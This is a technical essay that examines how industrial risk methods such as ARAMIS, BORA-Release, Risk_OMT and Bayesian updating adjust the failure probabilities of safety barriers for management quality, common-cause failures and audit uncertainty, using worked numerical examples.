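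The zero weight that ARAMIS gives safety culture for hardware barriers is more debatable. At Savannah River, four relief valves stayed in service for about a year past their test date, and the organisation's habits may well have contributed. However, ARAMIS already lowers the maintenance rating for overdue tests, so adjusting for culture as well would count the same lapse twice. Leaving culture out works if the auditors notice the overdue tests. Human barriers can still be penalised twice, because ARAMIS gives weight to both culture and commitment for them, and a workforce that habitually takes shortcuts is likely to score badly on both.

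### Where the ARAMIS formula breaks down

The formula raises the PFD of a reliable barrier proportionally more than that of an unreliable one. With the ratings from the reactor example, a rule-based action becomes 1.9 times as likely to fail if its design PFD is 0.1, 3.8 times as likely if it is 0.01, and 7.4 times as likely if it is 0.001.

It makes some sense that neglect should raise the failure probability of more reliable barriers by a larger factor. If neglect adds a fixed 0.005 to the probability of failure, it hardly matters for a barrier that fails once in ten demands, but a barrier that used to fail once in a thousand becomes six times as likely to fail. The exact size of the increase has no such justification, because it follows from the decision to multiply the logarithm. Schönbeck notes that Duijm and Goossens themselves indicated that this way of modelling is open to question.

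A more serious problem is that the weights for three of the four groups add up to more than 1. If a site scores zero on everything, the bracket for a rule-based action is 1 − 2.33 = −1.33, and a design PFD of 0.1 becomes 21, although a probability can't exceed 1. For an improvised action the result is about 480. Duijm gives no upper limit when describing the formula, so users have to cap the result at 1 themselves.

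A cap doesn't really solve the problem, because sites reach it well before their ratings become terrible. If a site scores 73 per cent on every issue, the formula gives every improvised action a 100 per cent chance of failure, however good its design PFD. For rule-based actions, this happens at 57 per cent. Yet an operator at a mediocre plant surely responds correctly to some alarms. The formula is therefore usable only for sites with fairly good ratings, such as the one in the user guide.

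For hardware, the formula has the opposite fault and penalises poor maintenance too little. Inspection and maintenance have a weight of only 17 per cent, so if a site buys and installs its valves perfectly but fails every maintenance requirement, a valve's PFD rises only from its design value of 0.015 to 0.031. At Savannah River, the five failures caused by late tests and poor storage would by themselves have raised the PFD to about 0.028. The ARAMIS figure for complete neglect is therefore barely higher than the result of these ordinary lapses. Under the usual formula for tested equipment, a site that made its test interval ten times longer than usual would have a PFD of about 0.15.

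ARAMIS also adjusts types of barrier more than individual barriers. All the hardware barriers at a site share the same weights and ratings, so a valve gets the same adjustment whether the crew that maintains it is careful or careless. Programmable shutdown systems also count as hardware, so the competence of the people who program them has no weight of its own and matters only if the auditors consider it under purchase and building.

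Duijm explains that the project chose general ratings because auditors can only make spot checks and must draw conclusions about all the barriers from them. A company's own analyst knows much more, such as the inspection plan for a particular valve. Duijm's program therefore also lets users attach specific measures to each barrier, which he thinks is more useful for showing the authorities what the company has done.

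### Where the weights come from

Schönbeck reports that Duijm and Goossens showed that the weights can be derived from statistics on the causes of accidents. Such statistics are hard to fit into this formula, although using them sounds better than guessing. For hardware, purchase, building and installation have a weight of 43 per cent. If a site with perfect maintenance improves them from 0 to 100 per cent, the formula gives 63 per cent fewer failures for a barrier with a design PFD of 0.1, but 95 per cent fewer for one with a design PFD of 0.001. A single share of past failures can't support both figures. Papazoglou's formula for a whole site has much the same weakness.

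Schönbeck adds that in some industries accidents are too rare to provide enough data. He suggests using dangerous faults that the site discovered before they could cause an accident, provided somebody investigated their causes. There are many more of these faults than accidents, though their causes may differ from those of faults that nobody discovers in time.

The usual alternative is to ask experts. The Norwegian project BORA did this for leaks on offshore oil and gas platforms. *Operational risk analysis* (Haugen, Seljelid and colleagues, 2007) describes how people in a workshop first judged individually how much each condition affected the probability of a particular failure, then discussed their judgements until they agreed. They gave each condition 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 points, and the analysts divided each score by the total so that the weights added up to 1. For the failure to carry out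 an independent check of completed work, the group gave work practice 10 points, supervision 6, communication 4 and time pressure 2, so work practice had a weight of 0.45 and time pressure 0.09.

The points express how much the probability changes when a condition goes from the best in the industry to the worst. An expert may find this easier to estimate than the exponent in ARAMIS, but hardly anyone has seen the same task done under both extremes with everything else unchanged. Agreement among experts is also weak evidence, since people who work in the same industry may share the same wrong impression.

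The project team had hoped to publish default weights for analysts who couldn't organise a workshop, but gave up the idea because they couldn't get access to enough platforms for case studies.

### BORA-Release: an average of scored conditions

BORA-Release, the project's method for leaks, starts with an error that could cause one, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position after maintenance. The analyst lists the barriers that might catch the error and breaks each of them down into simple failures. For each failure, the analyst then picks the relevant conditions from a list of thirty, which includes competence, fatigue, time pressure, tools and procedures. These conditions are called risk influencing factors. The probability follows from

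revised probability = industry average × Σ(wᵢ × Qᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of factor i, and Qᵢ is a number that depends on its state at the platform. The states go from A, the best standard in the industry, through C, the average, to F, the worst practice.

To turn the letters into numbers, experts estimate the lowest and highest values that the probability could have at any platform. Q for state A is the lowest value divided by the average, and Q for state F is the highest value divided by the average. Q for state C is always 1. State B is halfway between A and C, and states D and E are evenly spaced between C and F. If the probability could range from a tenth of the average to ten times the average, the Q values for states A to F are 0.1, 0.55, 1, 4, 7 and 10.

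Suppose a crew that should check its own work fails to do so in 1 per cent of cases, and this depends on work practice, time pressure and the work permit system. Let the weights be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a platform where work practice and time pressure are both in state D and the permit system is in state C, the sum is

0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4

and the probability goes up from 0.01 to 0.034.

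The formula gives the industry average probability when every factor is average, and the lowest or highest value the experts chose when every factor is in its best or worst state. Because the weights add up to 1, the result can't exceed 1 unless the experts choose an upper limit above 1. BORA-Release starts from an average, so it can lower or raise a probability. ARAMIS can only raise one, so it needs to start from a true design PFD rather than a pooled average.

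The two methods also combine weaknesses differently. ARAMIS multiplies their effects, while BORA-Release adds them. For a rule-based action with a design PFD of 0.1, failure in ARAMIS becomes 2.3 times as likely if competence is rated at 50 per cent, 1.9 times if staffing is, and 4.5 times if both are. Adding the same two effects would make failure 3.2 times as likely. Adding seems reasonable when each weakness causes its own failures, but multiplying seems better when one makes the other worse, as when an untrained operator is also alone on shift. Neither Duijm nor Haugen and colleagues have data that could settle this.

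In BORA-Release, good conditions do little to offset a bad one. With the range above, a single factor in state F with a weight of 0.1 outweighs all the others even if they are in state A, since 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09. This might be right for competence, but it seems excessive for tidiness, which is also on the list.

### One leak scenario and one platform

Haugen and colleagues illustrate the method with a crew that inspects pipes from the wells 28 times a year. Using average figures, the crew leaves a valve in the wrong position in 0.3 per cent of these jobs and misses about a third of these errors, which results in 0.028 leaks a year. When Haugen and colleagues put work practice, time pressure and the design of the controls in state D, "slightly worse than industry average", and leave everything else in state C, the leak frequency triples to 0.084 a year.

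A second person who checks the valves would reduce the frequency by 80 per cent under average conditions but only by 68 per cent under the worse ones, because the checker has to work with the same controls and under the same time pressure as the crew. An analyst who assumed average conditions would therefore overestimate the benefit of the check. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the probabilities in the example imply a reduction of 89 per cent under average conditions.

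The project also tested the scoring on a real platform, using four sources of information one at a time:

- A questionnaire survey of offshore workers led to only small adjustments. The analysts couldn't tell whether the platform was close to average or the survey was too blunt to show the difference.
- Reviews of the technical condition of safety systems, of the kind that the oil company Statoil carried out, were the most useful single source. The analysts still had to decide how relevant each remark was and avoid counting similar remarks twice.
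- Investigations of earlier accidents were too few to use systematically.
- Two or three people who worked in operations scored the factors themselves. They agreed quickly and never gave a score below D.

The scores from the operations staff led to no adjustment factor above 1 for any failure, meaning that they rated the platform average or better in every respect the method considered. Yet the platform had had more leaks than average, contrary to what the scores suggested. Haugen and colleagues say it is hard to know whether the scores were correct or the experts too optimistic. The comparison doesn't prove the scores wrong, because a platform may have more leaks than average through bad luck or because of its equipment. But it is the only check against actual leaks that Haugen and colleagues report from this study.

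The scale may have contributed to this. In the general method, F is the worst practice in the industry, so some platform must be in that state. For the case study, the team redefined F as an unacceptable condition with significant deficiencies compared to the legal minimum. To give an F, staff would have had to call their own platform illegal. The team defined D and E only as lying in between.

The team also assigned these two states values of 2.5 and 5.5, instead of the evenly spaced 4 and 7. In the example of the crew's own check, this would lower the revised probability by about a third, from 0.034 to 0.022. That difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of values for the middle of the scale and reflects nothing about the platform. Fixing F at 10 also removes the protection against impossible results. The crew overlooks its own error with a probability of 0.33, and multiplying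 that by 10 gives 3.3, which exceeds the maximum probability of 1.

Haugen and colleagues don't claim much precision. They write that the numbers matter less than the message of a systematic analysis, and they recommend the method mainly for comparing ways of reducing risk. This is a sensible use, because if time pressure contributes most to a calculated leak frequency, it is probably worth looking at even if the frequency is wrong by a factor of three.

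### Schönbeck's operational SIL

Schönbeck adapted ARAMIS to computer-based safety systems, for which engineers usually state a SIL. He calculates the level that the system has in operation from the level it was designed for:

operational SIL = (1 − θ × Σ RᵢWᵢ) × design SIL

Here θ, which experts have to estimate, is the share of the SIL that depends on human and organisational factors. The eight factors are maintenance management, procedures, conditions that encourage errors, housekeeping, compatible goals, communication, organisation and training. Their weights Wᵢ sum to 1. The rating Rᵢ is the share of checklist questions whose answers give cause for concern, so 0 is the best score and 1 the worst. One question is whether different versions of the same procedure are sometimes in circulation.

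Auditors have less room for optimism when they count answers than when they award a grade. But a site can correct the items on the checklist and change nothing else, so Schönbeck recommends using slightly different questions in the next audit.

In Schönbeck's invented example, a system is designed for SIL 3, θ is 0.5, and the eight factors have equal weights. The site does badly on compatible goals, with 13 worrying answers out of 20, and on training, with 11. The average rating over the eight factors is 0.29, so the operational SIL is (1 − 0.5 × 0.29) × 3, or about 2.6. Schönbeck rounds this to 3 and advises the site to improve before the level drops to 2.

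The rounding is too generous. A system with a PFD of exactly 0.001 is at the border of SIL 3, and applying the same reduction to the logarithm of its PFD, as ARAMIS does, gives 0.0028, which is well inside SIL 2. Schönbeck discusses this objection and offers a version that starts from the design PFD and rounds down. He kept the simpler version because a SIL also depends on requirements for how engineers design and manage the system, which a PFD doesn't capture. Both versions have an advantage over ARAMIS because θ can't exceed 1 and the result can't be an impossible probability.

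Nobody had applied the method when Schönbeck published it in 2007. He proposed testing it by checking whether systems with a large gap between design and operational SIL also fail more often than their designers expected. He thought testing the eight factors individually would be much harder, because a change in one tends to affect the others and a failure often has several causes.

### Measuring what management delivers

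Later research tried to replace some of the ratings with measurements. *Delivery systems* starts from the I-Risk idea that management supplies barriers with what they need, and develops it for competence. It divides barriers into five types and relates indicators of competence to how well each type performs. An indicator can be more transparent than an auditor's grade because other people can check it. The paper proposes that analysts could treat the other delivery systems similarly.

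This would take considerable work. Competence is probably one of the easier systems to measure, since a company can count qualifications and exercises, but it is less clear what to count for commitment or for settling conflicts. Li's doctoral thesis at Delft, *A Systematic and Quantitative Approach to Safety Management*, still describes quantifying what management delivers as a particular difficulty in applying such models.

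Adjusting each barrier separately also does not show how failures combine. In the reactor example, the same ratings for competence and communication raise the PFDs of both operator actions, but the calculation still treats the barriers as failing independently. Duijm says that management's role as a common cause of simultaneous failures needs to be better understood.

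## Treating weak management as a shared cause of failure

A site that neglects its relief valves probably neglects its shutdown valves too. Some analysts think that adjusting each safeguard's reliability estimate separately misses most of the harm from bad management, because backups are least reliable at the sites most likely to need them.

### Two barriers under the same management

Suppose that two barriers each have an average PFD of 0.01 across an industry. In the 10 per cent of cases where management is poor, the PFD of each is 0.05. In the rest it must be about 0.0056, or the average would not come to 0.01. Multiplying the averages gives a probability of 0.0001 that both barriers fail. But the two barriers at any one site have the same management, so the analyst should multiply within each group of sites first and average afterwards:

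0.1 × 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.0056² ≈ 0.00028

About nine-tenths of these double failures happen at the tenth of sites with poor management. The error grows with the number of barriers:

| Barriers | Multiplying the averages | Allowing for shared management | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00028 | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.000013 | 13 times |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000063 | 63 times |

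Adding a third barrier here cuts the probability of an accident to about a twentieth of its previous value, rather than the hundredth expected on paper, because most of the remaining risk comes from sites where the third barrier is also weak.

For two barriers, the amount that the simple multiplication leaves out is

m × (1 − m) × d₁ × d₂

where m is the probability that management is poor, and d₁ and d₂ are the amounts by which poor management raises the two PFDs. In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.0444² ≈ 0.00018.

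The formula also shows when separate adjustments are good enough. If an auditor knows for certain that a site's management is poor, m is 1 and the missing amount is zero. The analyst can then use 0.05 for each barrier, as ARAMIS in effect does, and multiply these values. The missing amount is no longer zero if the auditor might be wrong, or if management might get worse before the next audit.

### One mistake repeated on every safeguard

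In this example, poor management only makes each barrier more likely to fail. It can also disable every copy of a safeguard at once, when staff repeat the same mistake on each. Ghosh and Apostolakis describe several such incidents in *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety*. In 1999, a reactor running at full power briefly had none of its four emergency diesel generators available because a switch was in the wrong position on each. In 1995, both core spray pumps at another reactor were out of action for a week before anyone noticed. Workers had not properly reconnected the motors after a leak test.

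A general weakness can't easily account for the generators. With a PFD of 0.05 each, all four would fail together in only about six out of a million demands. Engineers therefore often add a term for common-cause failures. They assume that a fraction β of a component's failures affects its copies too, so the probability that two copies both fail is roughly

β × PFD + PFD²

β can have a very large effect. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with digital control systems in nuclear plants, uses a scheme that derives β from grades for eight sub-factors. The grades run from A to E, and here A is the worst. The analyst adds up the points for the grades and divides by 51,000, which gives a β of 0.3 for A throughout and 0.001 for E throughout. For two components with a PFD of 0.01, the probability of a double failure is about 0.003 in the first case and 0.00011 in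 the second.

Risk studies mostly apply such factors to identical components, but poor management can also disable different kinds of equipment. Ghosh and Apostolakis cite an event in which there was strong evidence that one weakness in how the organisation set priorities had led to the main failures in both a start-up boiler and a steam dump valve. They note that risk studies typically leave out shared failures of dissimilar equipment.

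They also report an analysis of 48 events at US nuclear plants. Human errors were among the root causes of 37, and about four-fifths of the 270 errors in these events were latent, meaning they stayed hidden until something else went wrong. This matters for shared causes because staff can repair a fault they notice before the next one arises, whereas hidden faults can accumulate until one demand exposes them all. But an analysis of events that went wrong can't show how often poor management leads to a shared failure, because it leaves out badly run plants where nothing happened.

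### Splitting failures between chance and management

*Modelling of Safety Barriers Including Human and Organisational Factors* (Markert, Duijm and Thommesen, 2013) proposes a way to include shared management causes of failure in a plant's risk study. Duijm had worked on ARAMIS, which leaves these causes out.

They begin by asking ordinary staff what share of a barrier's failures each management activity causes. In their example, a barrier has a PFD of 0.1. Half of its failures are random, 30 per cent come from poor instruction of operators, 15 per cent from faulty operating procedures and 5 per cent from the user interface. The three management causes therefore have probabilities of 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005. Random failures have a probability of 0.053, slightly more than 0.05, because two causes sometimes coincide.

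They then consider two barriers whose procedures come from the same management process. A deficient process makes the barriers fail with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.04. Treating the barriers as independent gives a probability of 0.005 that both fail. Allowing for the shared process raises this to 0.005244, about 5 per cent more.

The amount added here is larger than in the first example, at 0.00024 compared with 0.00018. It nearly tripled the probability of joint failure there but makes little difference here, because these barriers are so unreliable that they already fail together by chance in one out of 200 demands, compared with one out of 10,000 in the first example.

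The effect would therefore be much larger for better barriers. The formula above roughly reproduces Markert and colleagues' result if the process is deficient in 10 per cent of cases. On the same assumption, if the barriers had PFDs of 0.01 and 0.005 and the shared process harmed them just as much, the probability of both failing would be about 0.00034. Multiplying the averages would give 0.00005, which is too low by a factor of nearly seven.

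The effect also grows when barriers share more than one process. Markert and colleagues expect this but don't calculate it. If their two barriers also shared operator instruction and interface design, and each process did harm in proportion to its share of the failures, the probability of a double failure would rise by about a quarter. It would rise by more than half if all three processes were always deficient at the same time. Markert and colleagues think something like this happens in major accidents, and cite the 1984 Bhopal disaster as a case where safety management declined throughout an organisation. In their general model, a fault in company policy or leadership can weaken every process below it.

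The size of the effect depends on how often management is poor and how much it then raises the PFD, which the shares of failures don't separate. Procedures may cause 15 per cent of failures because they are often slightly wrong or because they are occasionally disastrous. In the first example, suppose that management is poor in only 2 per cent of cases but raises the PFD to 0.25. The average PFD is still 0.01, but the probability that both barriers fail rises to 0.0013, nearly five times as high as before. Vatn (2025) similarly notes in *Risk influence modelling* that counting the ships that have hit reefs doesn't separate how dangerous a reef is from how many reefs there are.

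Markert and colleagues would therefore ask staff a second question: if one barrier failed because of a fault in its procedure, how likely is a similar barrier to fail because of a fault in its own? The question is sensible because staff may know that the same person wrote both procedures in the same week. But they will seldom have seen both barriers fail, so their answer is still a guess about a rare event.

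### Following the work from task to task

In *The work process analysis model (WPAM)*, Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis (1994) look for shared causes of failure in the way a nuclear plant organises its work. Plants do most jobs in a standard sequence. According to Ghosh and Apostolakis, a typical job is prioritised, planned, scheduled and carried out, then the equipment is returned to its normal settings and the work is documented. A weakness in one of these steps can affect equipment that has nothing else in common. For example, if the planners habitually leave out the test after a repair, a pump and a valve may both go back into service faulty, even though different fitters worked on them.

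The model connects organisational factors, such as communication or technical knowledge, to these work processes and then to the plant's risk study. Davoudian and colleagues calculate new probabilities not only for component failures but also for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident. This is the right place to make the correction, because a cut set shows which failures have to coincide. If its components depend on the same work process, their joint failure probability should rise by more than their separate PFDs suggest.

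Davoudian and colleagues demonstrate the calculation on one cut set and test how much organisational improvements would reduce the risk. A full risk study can contain thousands of cut sets, so one case is little evidence of how practical the method is for a whole plant. The method also suits routine maintenance better than emergencies, when people may have to act without a planned sequence of tasks.

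### Bayesian networks and the judgements they need

Many later models represent shared causes with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each condition to the things it influences. Each item has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the items that point to it. In the first example, arrows would run from management to two barriers. Each barrier's table would have two rows, with a PFD of 0.05 if management is poor and 0.0056 if it is not.

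The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If the first barrier fails, the probability that management is poor rises from 10 to 50 per cent, since half of all failures occur under poor management. This raises the PFD of the second barrier from 0.01 to 0.028. Staff who find a relief valve stuck should therefore worry more about the site's other safeguards, including ones of a different type, and can use a network to calculate how much their PFDs rise.

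The difficulty is filling in the tables. If three conditions influence an operator's action and each has three possible states, the table has 27 rows. With six states each, like the grades A to F in BORA-Release, it has 216 rows, and with five such conditions it has 7,776. For every row, somebody would have to judge how often an operator fails under that combination, such as competence B, time pressure E and procedures C, even though nobody has seen most of the combinations.

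Markert and colleagues avoid large tables by allowing only two states, faulty or not faulty. A table for five conditions then needs 32 rows, but a mediocre procedure has to count as either faulty or not faulty. Lin (2011) worked on a Dutch model of accident risk for whole flights, from gate to gate. In *Safety Management and Risk Modelling in Aviation*, she reports that the strong emphasis on numbers restricted what the model could include about management. In two experiments, she had people compare management influences in pairs. People can more easily say which of two conditions matters more than put a probability on either, but the resulting ranking still has to be tied to failure probabilities.

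A safety-culture survey can be one input to such a network. In *A Study of Safety Culture Assessment Framework for Process Industries*, Son (2016) developed a questionnaire and used some of its topics, including leadership, as conditions in a network. These conditions influence the failure probabilities in a model of a high-temperature protection system and the events after a gas release. Son took the scenario from a 2006 accident at the company Universal Form Clamp.

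Son ran the network in both directions. He worsened the scores for leadership and resource allocation to see how the risk changed, and he set a target failure probability to see what state of safety culture it would require. The survey answers were invented, so the thesis demonstrates the calculation but offers no evidence that real answers predict failures. A manager could easily mistake the result of the reverse calculation for a culture score that makes the plant safe enough, but the result depends on every judgement in the tables.

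### Risk_OMT: the audit score as uncertain evidence

The methods in the previous section treat an audit score as the true condition of the site. Risk_OMT, the Norwegian successor to BORA-Release, treats the score as evidence about a condition that nobody can observe directly. Vatn (2011) sets out the mathematics in *Risk_OMT*.

The method arranges risk influencing factors on two levels. Lower-level factors, such as time pressure and technical documentation, directly affect how often people make errors. Each depends on one upper-level factor, such as the management of tasks or of information. Poor management of tasks is a shared cause of failure because it is likely to make several lower-level factors poor too.

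Like BORA-Release, Risk_OMT uses weights and a lowest and highest probability for each error. A formula gives the probabilities in between, so the model doesn't need a large table. Each factor has a true state between 0 and 1, where 0 is the best. The grades A to F stand for the midpoints of six equal intervals, so D is 7/12, or 0.58. An auditor's score is correct on average but has a random error, whose size the analyst must choose.

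Vatn converts each score into an equivalent number of observations. For a score s whose error has a variance V, this number is

n = s × (1 − s) / V

A D counts as only about six observations if the standard error is 0.2, which is slightly more than one grade, but as 97 if the standard error is 0.05.

Suppose the probability of an operator error depends only on time pressure, and ranges from 0.001 in the best state to 0.1 in the worst. The auditors give time pressure a D. If the analyst treats this grade as exact, the error probability is 0.015. If the score has a standard error of 0.2 and there is no other information, there is only about a one-third chance that the true state is D, and about a one-quarter chance each that it is C or E. The error probability then has a 90 per cent chance of lying between about 0.0035 and 0.05. A more careful audit, with a standard error of 0.05, would narrow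 this range to between 0.010 and 0.021.

A multiplier would turn the D into one new figure and hide that this figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three or four. The uncertainty also raises the average probability a little, from 0.015 to 0.019 for the rough audit, because a state worse than D adds more to it than an equally better state takes away.

The uncertainty matters more when two operator actions depend on the same time pressure. If the auditors were too generous, both actions are less reliable than they appear:

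| How the analyst treats the D | Probability that one action fails | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| As exact | 0.015 | 0.00022 |
| As uncertain, averaged separately for each action | 0.019 | 0.00035 |
| As uncertain, with the same true state for both | 0.019 | 0.00057 |

The practical version of Risk_OMT produces the middle row. The project tried to put everything into one Bayesian network, but existing software didn't have the memory or speed to handle a complete risk study. The practical version is a hybrid that uses a network only for the factors, then passes a single average probability for each error to an ordinary risk calculation. This last step drops much of the effect of a shared cause, and Vatn acknowledges that it underestimates the risk when one factor influences several probabilities.

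A separate common-cause factor, β, makes up for part of this. It starts at 0.05 for mistakes, omissions and violations, and at 0.03 for slips and lapses. The analyst raises or lowers it according to whether the same crew does both tasks, how close together the tasks are, and how much stress and complexity they involve. The starting values are deliberately lower than the literature suggests, because Vatn thought that dependence between errors mattered more after an accident had begun than during the maintenance work that might cause a leak.

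If a crew makes a mistake in 1 per cent of jobs and an independent check misses 10 per cent of mistakes, a mistake gets through in 0.1 per cent of jobs. With average stress and complexity, β is 0.075 if the crew checks its own work, and mistakes get through in 0.175 per cent of jobs. If a different crew does the check, β is only 0.008 and the rate is 0.108 per cent. In this model, using a different crew therefore reduces missed mistakes considerably, even if the second crew is no more careful than the first. However, the ninefold difference in β comes from giving the similarity of the crews a weight of 3, which is a judgement based on a literature that Vatn himself describes as inconsistent.

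### How accurate is a score?

The results depend heavily on how much error the analyst assumes in the scores, and audits alone can't determine it. Time pressure may get a D at a platform where the management of tasks gets a B. Either the auditors misjudged one of them, or time pressure really is worse than the management of tasks would suggest. Vatn can estimate the total variation from many such pairs of scores, but not how much of it comes from each source. Without other information, he assumes that the variance of the scoring error is a quarter of the real variation.

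This choice affects how much a bad score changes the model's estimate. Suppose the analyst is sure that the management of tasks deserves its B and expects time pressure to follow it fairly closely, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A score of D for time pressure, with a standard error of 0.2, then moves the estimate only to halfway between B and C. That correction is sensible if the score was careless, but if the crew really is overworked under managers with excellent plans, it discounts the most useful finding of the audit. Having two teams score the same platform independently would help, because the true state is the same for both and any difference between their scores must be scoring error.

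Even this would not reveal an error that all the auditors share. Risk_OMT allows for auditors who are sometimes too harsh and sometimes too generous, but it assumes that their scores are right on average. If the operations staff in the BORA case study were too optimistic about their platform, widening the uncertainty around their scores would still leave the estimate centred on the wrong value.

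## Letting observed failures correct the figure, with the audit as a starting point

If every auditor rates a site too generously, the site's failures might reveal the error, but more audits won't. Bayesian statisticians therefore use an audit for a starting estimate at most, and then correct that estimate using the site's test results and failures.

The calculation uses the same rule of probability as the Bayesian networks in the previous section, but with counts of failures in place of tables of judgements. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing what the analyst believes about a failure rate before seeing the site's data. Combining the prior with the data gives an updated distribution, called the posterior.

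### Failures on demand

Take an emergency pump that sometimes doesn't start. The analyst can describe its PFD, p, with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). The mean is a / (a + b), and the density is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

If the pump fails in k out of n test starts, the probability of that record is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Bayes' rule multiplies this expression by the prior, which adds the exponents and gives a posterior of Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The analyst adds the failures to a and the successes to b, so a prior of Beta(1, 99) carries as much weight as a record of one failure in 100 starts.

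Suppose industry data give a prior of Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 0.01. An audit then finds poor maintenance, and the analyst doubles the mean by using Beta(1, 49). After one failure in 200 starts, the results are:

- with the generic prior, Beta(2, 298), whose mean is 2/300, or 0.0067
- with the prior adjusted for the audit, Beta(2, 248), whose mean is 2/250, or 0.0080

The twofold difference has shrunk to a factor of 1.2. This is small compared with the remaining uncertainty, since even the generic posterior has a 90 per cent range from about 0.0012 to 0.016.

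The result depends on how the analyst doubles the mean. Beta(2, 98) and Beta(1, 49) both have a mean of 0.02, but the first carries the weight of 100 starts and the second only 50. After one failure in 200 starts, the mean of Beta(2, 98) becomes 3/300, or 0.01, which is still 1.5 times the generic result. If the pump never fails, Beta(2, 98) gives twice the generic estimate however many tests the site runs. The analyst can't use an audit score to choose between the two priors. That choice can matter as much as the score when a safeguard has never failed, a case for which software researchers have developed more cautious methods.

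### Failures over time

For a relief valve, which usually sticks between tests, the share of failed tests overstates the average PFD. At Savannah River this share was 6.7 per cent, about twice the average PFD of 0.033, because by the time a valve is tested it has had the whole interval in which to stick. For such equipment it is better to update the annual failure rate and then convert it to a PFD.

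The usual prior for a rate *λ* is a gamma distribution. Gamma(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a* / *b* and counts as much as observing *a* failures in *b* years. After *k* failures in *t* years, the posterior is Gamma(*a* + *k*, *b* + *t*).

With an invented generic prior of Gamma(1, 100), the 13 failures in 738 years at Savannah River give Gamma(14, 838), a rate of 0.0167 a year. If an audit had first led the analyst to double the prior mean, using Gamma(1, 50), the rate would be 0.0178. The PFDs are 0.032 and 0.034, so the audit hardly matters. For a site with one valve and ten years without a failure, the same two priors give 0.009 and 0.017 a year, so the audit nearly doubles the estimate.

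The audit should inform only the prior. The site's own failures already reflect its management, so multiplying the updated rate by a management factor would count management twice.

### Where the audit still matters

The table shows how the influence of the audit fades for the emergency pump if it passes every test:

| Tests so far | Mean with Beta(1, 99) | Mean with Beta(1, 49) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
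| 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.0091 | 0.0167 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0100 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 0.0033 | 0.0040 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.00091 | 0.00095 | 1.05 |

With these two priors, the ratio depends only on the number of tests, not on how many failed. A site that starts its pump every month reaches 200 tests in 17 years. A single relief valve that is tested in the workshop every 3.8 years would take 760 years. An operator's improvised response to an emergency may never face a realistic test.

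Audits therefore matter most for safeguards that a site rarely tests or needs, but these are also the safeguards for which it is hardest to check whether the audit was right. One failure in 200 starts is about 1.4 times as probable under the generic prior as under the prior adjusted for the poor audit, which is very weak evidence against the audit. Ten starts without a failure are only 1.1 times as probable under the generic prior, which is almost no evidence.

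The same problem affects the worst accidents. Fossan and Sæbø (2018), in *Process leak for offshore installations frequency assessment model*, report only three leaks of more than 100 kilograms a second on Norwegian offshore installations from 2001 to 2017, or about one per installation every 400 years of operation. They note that their model would remain valid even if two more such leaks happened tomorrow, one of them over 300 kilograms a second.

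An installation that has halved its small leaks may not have halved its large ones, so small leaks are an imperfect substitute for large ones, even though there are many more of them. In Norway, small leaks have become much rarer since the 1990s, but it is less clear that large ones have. As a result, large leaks now make up a bigger share of the total.

Failure records are also slow to reveal a change in management. Suppose the site with one failure in 200 starts gets new owners who cut maintenance, and the pump's true PFD rises to 0.05. The expected three failures in the next 60 starts would raise the posterior mean from 0.0067 to only 5/360, or 0.014. The analyst could give older data less weight, but would have to judge how much less. A new audit might reveal the cuts within months.

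### Generic priors in nuclear practice

Nuclear engineers have unusually good generic data. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, publishes average figures for component failures and for events that can start an accident at American nuclear plants. A plant can use these as priors and update them with its own records. According to O'Reilly's *Appendix B Generic Failure Data*, the laboratory's 2020 update cautions analysts to check that the prior is consistent with the plant's data.

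This check matters because the formula produces an answer even when the prior and the data clearly conflict. If the emergency pump failed in ten of its 200 starts, the generic prior would give a posterior mean of 0.037, below the observed failure rate of 0.05. Under that prior, the probability of ten or more failures was below 2 per cent. The analyst should find out whether the pump is of a different type, whether someone recorded the failures wrongly, or whether the plant really is unusual. An audit could help here even though the plant has plenty of tests.

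An industry-wide prior can also be wrong. Fossan and Sæbø compared the model Norwegian analysts had previously used with the leaks that occurred from 2006 to 2017. The model predicted about three times as many small leaks as occurred and ten times as many large ones. It relied on British data from 1992 to 2010, a period in which leaks became much less frequent. The equipment counts in the British database had also not been updated after 2005, which inflated the rates, and the model's developers had deliberately weighted it towards large holes.

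An error of this size is comparable to the largest corrections in the MANAGER audits, whose factors ranged from 0.5 to 8. Matching the estimate to the small leaks at an average installation would have required a management factor of about 0.3, and someone might easily have credited the installation's managers for the difference.

### Separating real differences from luck

Before analysts use an audit to explain why some sites fail more often than others, they need to know how much of the difference is real. Fossan and Sæbø report 104 leaks of more than 10 kilograms between 2006 and 2017, on 86 installations with a combined 899 years of operation. The average installation therefore had 1.2 leaks in about ten years.

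The model predicts leaks from the number of valves, flanges and other pieces of equipment on each installation. The paper mentions maintenance, training and work culture as further influences, but the model omits them. The paper attributes much of the gap between predicted and actual leaks to "stochastic effects", a term that covers both luck and these omitted influences. Only luck is random, so an installation with badly trained crews should keep having more leaks than predicted, while an unlucky one should return to the average.

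The table shows how many of the 86 installations one would expect to have each number of leaks, if all were the same size and operated for the same time. The true rates are either identical or vary between installations according to a gamma distribution:

| Leaks | Identical rates | Standard deviation half the mean | Standard deviation equal to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 30 | 39 |
| 1 | 31 | 28 | 21 |
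| 2 | 19 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 or more | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Even if all the installations were equally safe, 26 would have no leaks and about ten would have three or more. Chance could therefore easily explain the mismatch between scores and leaks in the BORA case study.

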